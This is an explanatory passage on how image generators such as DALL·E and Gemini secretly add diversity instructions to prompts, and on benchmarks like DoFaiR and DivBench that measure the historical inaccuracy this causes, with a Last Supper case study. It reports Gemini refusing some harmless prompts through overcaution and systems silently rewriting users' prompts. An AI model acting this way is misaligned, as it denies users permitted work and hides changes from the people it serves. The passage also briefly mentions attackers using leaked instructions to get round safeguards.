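The score is 0 when every subject is evenly split between groups and 1 when every subject falls entirely into one group. Adding "from diverse cultures" to prompts for wedding pictures lowered Stable Diffusion's score for Western against non-Western from 0.92 to 0.33. For police officers and doctors, adding "irrespective of their skin color" lowered the skin-colour score from 1 to 0.5.

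These improvements are uncertain. Bansal and colleagues also tried irrelevant sentences, and one of them, "if honesty is the best policy", lowered Stable Diffusion's gender score from 0.82 to 0.53, while the sentence about gender lowered it only to 0.68. The skin-colour sentence also cut the average number of good pictures per profession from 8.5 to 3.5, apparently out of nine, which left few to count. Sometimes the bias reversed, as when Stable Diffusion drew more policewomen than policemen. The researchers say they weren't recommending such sentences as a practical way to reduce bias.

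OpenAI was already using a hidden version by then. In July 2022, it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it had begun to diversify the people in images whenever a prompt left out race and gender. Users in its internal test were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

The company didn't explain the method, but outsiders soon worked it out. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", presumably because the system had added that word to the end of the prompt. OpenAI then confirmed that it added a race and gender to vague prompts, with weights based on the world's population. Such weights may suit a prompt for a firefighter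 in no particular country, but they are a poor guide to the race and gender of the people in a specific scene such as the Last Supper.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used a language model to add diversity instructions to prompts. Early testers had received images of mostly white, young, female people, so OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT followed when rewriting prompts. This raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0 on the company's own test of how well the rewriting worked. Using a second model to rewrite the prompt further raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched the simpler version because of speed and complexity. It also acknowledged that rewriting could change what a prompt meant, and that early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to things that weren't human.

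One example from 2024 resembles the Last Supper. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a short prompt about the German politician Martin Häusling having dinner with staff. DALL·E 3's API returned a long rewritten version, in which a "Caucasian" man sat at a large table with a Middle Eastern woman, a Hispanic man, a Black woman and a South Asian man.

### Popes, Vikings and German soldiers

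Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing plainly inaccurate historical scenes it had produced. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to draw white people. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) also mentions female popes. In one widely shared example, a request for a pope produced a woman and a Black man in papal robes.

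The image of a female pope is more clearly wrong than the image of a Black pope. The Catholic Church admits only men to the office, so a woman contradicts both its rules and its history. A Black man could become pope, and the user hadn't named a pope or a century. Church tradition also counts three early popes as African, although nobody knows their skin colour.

Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February 2024. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world might want one when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

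Raghavan, a senior vice president, didn't explain what the tuning involved. Many commentators blamed hidden prompt rewriting, but his account doesn't show whether the problem came from an added instruction, from training or from both.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff clearer product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). In August 2024, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again, starting with paying users and using a newer image model.

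The change didn't produce lasting balance in Google's systems. When Balestrio tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in January 2026, face-analysis software labelled nearly everyone in its pictures of "a person" white. The test used the programming interface, so the Gemini app may have behaved differently.

### What DoFaiR measured

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of error. It defines demographic factuality as how faithfully an image shows the real mix of races or genders among the people in a historical event. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender, each pairing an event with a group that took part in it.

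GPT-4o proposed the events for combinations of six world regions, eleven periods from 1700 to 2024, and the group that made up the majority. It also suggested three kinds of participant for each event. The researchers then searched Wikipedia for evidence of who was present, and GPT-4o used the passages they found to label the largest group and all the groups involved. The researchers dropped cases without evidence and sampled the rest to balance the regions. Two volunteers checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

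The plain prompt asked for the faces of representative people from the group. The researchers then added either a request for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups), adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, or ENTIGEN's "irrespective of" sentence. DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated the images, and FairFace sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

Two of the measures are easiest to follow with an example. The Founding Fathers of the United States were all white. Suppose a picture of them contains White, Black, East Asian and Latino faces. It is right about four of the seven racial groups, because White people are correctly present and three other groups are correctly absent. Its accuracy on the groups involved is therefore 4/7, or 57%. The diversity divergence is the number of groups drawn minus the number really there, divided by the number of possible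 groups:

(4 − 1) / 7 ≈ 43%

The two instructions increased DALL·E 3's divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66% on average and reduced factual accuracy by 11.03%. Both figures are relative changes, and the first combines very different results for race and gender. In the published scores, divergence rose by about 57% for race, from 19.0% to an average of 29.7%, and by about 307% for gender. The gender increase is so large mainly because the starting value was only 5.2%.

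The gender scores may also contain a mistake. With the first instruction, all four gender scores are identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, probably because someone copied a row. The 11.03% figure matches the fall in accuracy on the groups involved for gender with the second instruction. Averaging that fall over both instructions and both traits gives about 11.4%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

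The race results are more relevant to depictions of sacred figures. With the instructions, DALL·E 3's accuracy on the groups involved fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%, and Stable Diffusion's fell from 63.7% to about 59.7%. The instructions made the pictures more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or roughly a third of all the race cases.

Even the plain prompts often produced the wrong mix of people. This may be partly because OpenAI's API for DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts automatically. If it did so here, the plain prompts were already diversified to some extent.

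### Looking up the facts first

In Wan and colleagues' remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, a language model works out who was present before the image model generates the image. Depending on the version, the language model relies on its training or on passages retrieved from Wikipedia. It then turns its conclusion into an instruction, which the system adds to the prompt alongside the request for diversity.

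The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race with the first diversity instruction:

| Prompt | Largest group correct | Groups involved correct | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Diversity instruction | 72.3% | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 21.1% |
| The same, with facts from the language model | 80.0% | 66.1% | 22.0% |
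| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 15.0% |

With the second instruction, retrieval raised accuracy on the groups involved from 56.4% to 69.5%. Both retrieval results are better than the plain prompt's, so looking up the facts more than made up for the accuracy lost to the diversity instructions. Asking the language model only to "think step by step" was less reliable. It sometimes correctly identified an event's participants as all men, then generated a plan to add women anyway.

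The test favours retrieval, however, because GPT-4o drew the answer key from Wikipedia and the remedy searched Wikipedia in the same way, so both could repeat the same error. The researchers also tried the longer prompts on Stable Diffusion, but the prompts distorted its pictures so badly that the full test covered only DALL·E 3.

The events all date from 1700 or later, so none is biblical. A search about the Last Supper would return descriptions of Leonardo's painting as well as evidence about first-century Judea, and the language model would have to distinguish between them.

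Friedrich and colleagues tested a simpler remedy in 2025. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 prompts. Twenty, such as "farmer", should produce varied people, while the others fix either gender or race. "Pope", "catholic priest" and "nun" are among those that fix gender. They made 100 pictures per prompt and scored two kinds of mistake:

precision = correct groups drawn / all groups drawn

recall = correct groups drawn / all correct groups

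A model that draws both men and women as popes has a precision of 1/2 for gender, because only one of the two is correct. A model that draws farmers from only one of the four racial groups has a recall of 1/4 for race.

Most models had high precision and low recall, meaning they rarely added people who didn't suit the prompt but left out many who did. Adobe Firefly was more likely than the others to add unsuitable people and less likely to leave out suitable ones. The best method used a language model to identify which genders and racial groups suited each prompt, took a majority vote over several answers, and wrote the result into the prompt. This improved both precision and recall in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

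A diversity instruction can therefore add variety without producing female popes, if the context is checked first. But the benchmark's four racial groups were African, East Asian, Indian and Western, so it couldn't distinguish a Judean apostle from a European one.

Removing diversity instructions wouldn't make historical pictures accurate either. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) made 30,000 pictures with three open models, using prompts that didn't ask for diversity, such as "A person listening to music in the 17th century". The pictures generally showed a larger share of white people than GPT-4o estimated for each period. For religion and farming, though, they sometimes showed far more non-white people than estimated. The estimates aren't historical records, so only the large differences mean much.

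### The Last Supper with three instructions

The comparison below is inferred from the evidence so far and is not an experimental result. It assumes that a user asks for "the Last Supper" and the system adds either nothing, "vary ethnicity" or "first-century Judean Jews" to the prompt.

| Added instruction | What it would probably correct | What it would probably leave or break |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | European faces and a table like Leonardo's would remain |
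| "Vary ethnicity" | The apostles would no longer all look European | Some would look as if they came from places with no part in the story |
| "First-century Judean Jews" | More faces would suit the region, and perhaps the clothes too | Modern signs of Jewishness could appear |

Without an added diversity instruction, the scene would be easy to recognise, which may be enough for someone making a church poster, but it would be a poor illustration for a history lesson.

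An instruction to "vary ethnicity" would replace one inaccuracy with another. It might also leave Jesus European, as the dinner prompt did with Häusling, and vary only the people around him. The result could look like a white leader with followers from every continent, a message the user didn't ask for. The instruction also wouldn't remove a cross from the wall or a communion chalice from the table. But a church that wants the apostles to represent all humanity might prefer this version, and painters have long taken similar liberties.

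"First-century Judean Jews" is closest to the history, although most of the disciples came from Galilee, north of Judea. But image models associate the word "Jews" with kippahs and black hats, which became customary centuries after the Last Supper. The models might also give Judas the features of an antisemitic caricature, as some old paintings do. The men would probably still sit upright along one side of a table, although the Gospels describe them as reclining.

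Describing the scene might work better than naming the group. A user could ask for thirteen men with olive-brown skin, dark hair and plain tunics, reclining around a low table. This would avoid some of the associations with the word "Jews", but it might not overcome the default, since IMPLICIT-Bench found that models follow requests that contradict a stereotype less reliably than requests that match it. The ChatGPT pictures of Gospel scenes don't show whether it would, because none of their prompts specified a Judean appearance.

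DoFaiR's measures would rank some of these pictures oddly. If "Middle Eastern" is the only correct group, an all-European Last Supper matches on five of the seven groups (71%) and has a diversity divergence of zero. A picture with White, Black, East Asian and Middle Eastern apostles matches on only four (57%) and has a divergence of 43%. The varied picture scores worse on both measures, even though it is the only one with an apostle who looks Middle Eastern.

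### Should the provider add instructions without telling the user?

The best argument for hidden instructions is that they help people who would never ask for diversity. Someone who has only seen pictures of a pale Jesus may not think to request a different one. Varying the people shown for "a Muslim family" could also correct a real error, because most Muslims live outside the Middle East. The instruction would have to be tailored to the group, though, because most Sikhs have roots in Punjab and an even mix of races would misrepresent them. Varying race and gender also wouldn't stop a model from putting a headscarf on every Muslim woman.

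Hidden instructions can also override a user's request. A user who gets a strange picture can't tell whether the image model or the added text caused it, so they don't know what to change. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that such secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge the models. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called OpenAI's 2022 update a "sticking plaster", because it made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind the data.

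Providers could answer much of this criticism by showing the added text and letting users remove it. In the user study in *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), participants liked diverse pictures better when the interface explained their context. One participant objected that pictures of racially mixed Second World War soldiers were inaccurate and could mislead people about racism. A picture can still mislead if someone copies it without the explanation, but the user would at least know what the system had changed.

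*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the hidden instructions given to chatbots, lists several reasons companies have for secrecy, including that attackers could use the exact wording to get around safeguards and that critics could use statements of values to accuse a company of political bias. The first reason is weak for an instruction to vary people's ethnicity, which doesn't guard against anything dangerous. Google was accused of political bias over Gemini anyway.

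Outsiders often have to infer the added instructions from the pictures. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), which covers only gender, attributes DALL·E's unusually large number of women to hidden words added to the prompt. Even a revised prompt, which can introduce its own stereotypes, doesn't show the instruction that produced it.

OpenAI disclosed more about diversity instructions in its 2023 account of DALL·E 3 than in its latest documents. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that can search the web before generating an image. This resembles Wan and colleagues' remedy, but OpenAI reports no test of whether it makes depictions of people in historical scenes more accurate. Neither that document nor *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) mentions instructions to vary the people in images or measures how varied they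 are.

The newer document does mention religion in its safety tests, where it lists "religious figures" and "religious satire" in a mixed category of content to guard against, along with faked pictures of real people. OpenAI tested this category with prompts it had written to break its rules, and the safeguards blocked 23.9% of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models. OpenAI doesn't explain which religious figures it means or what makes a picture of one unacceptable.
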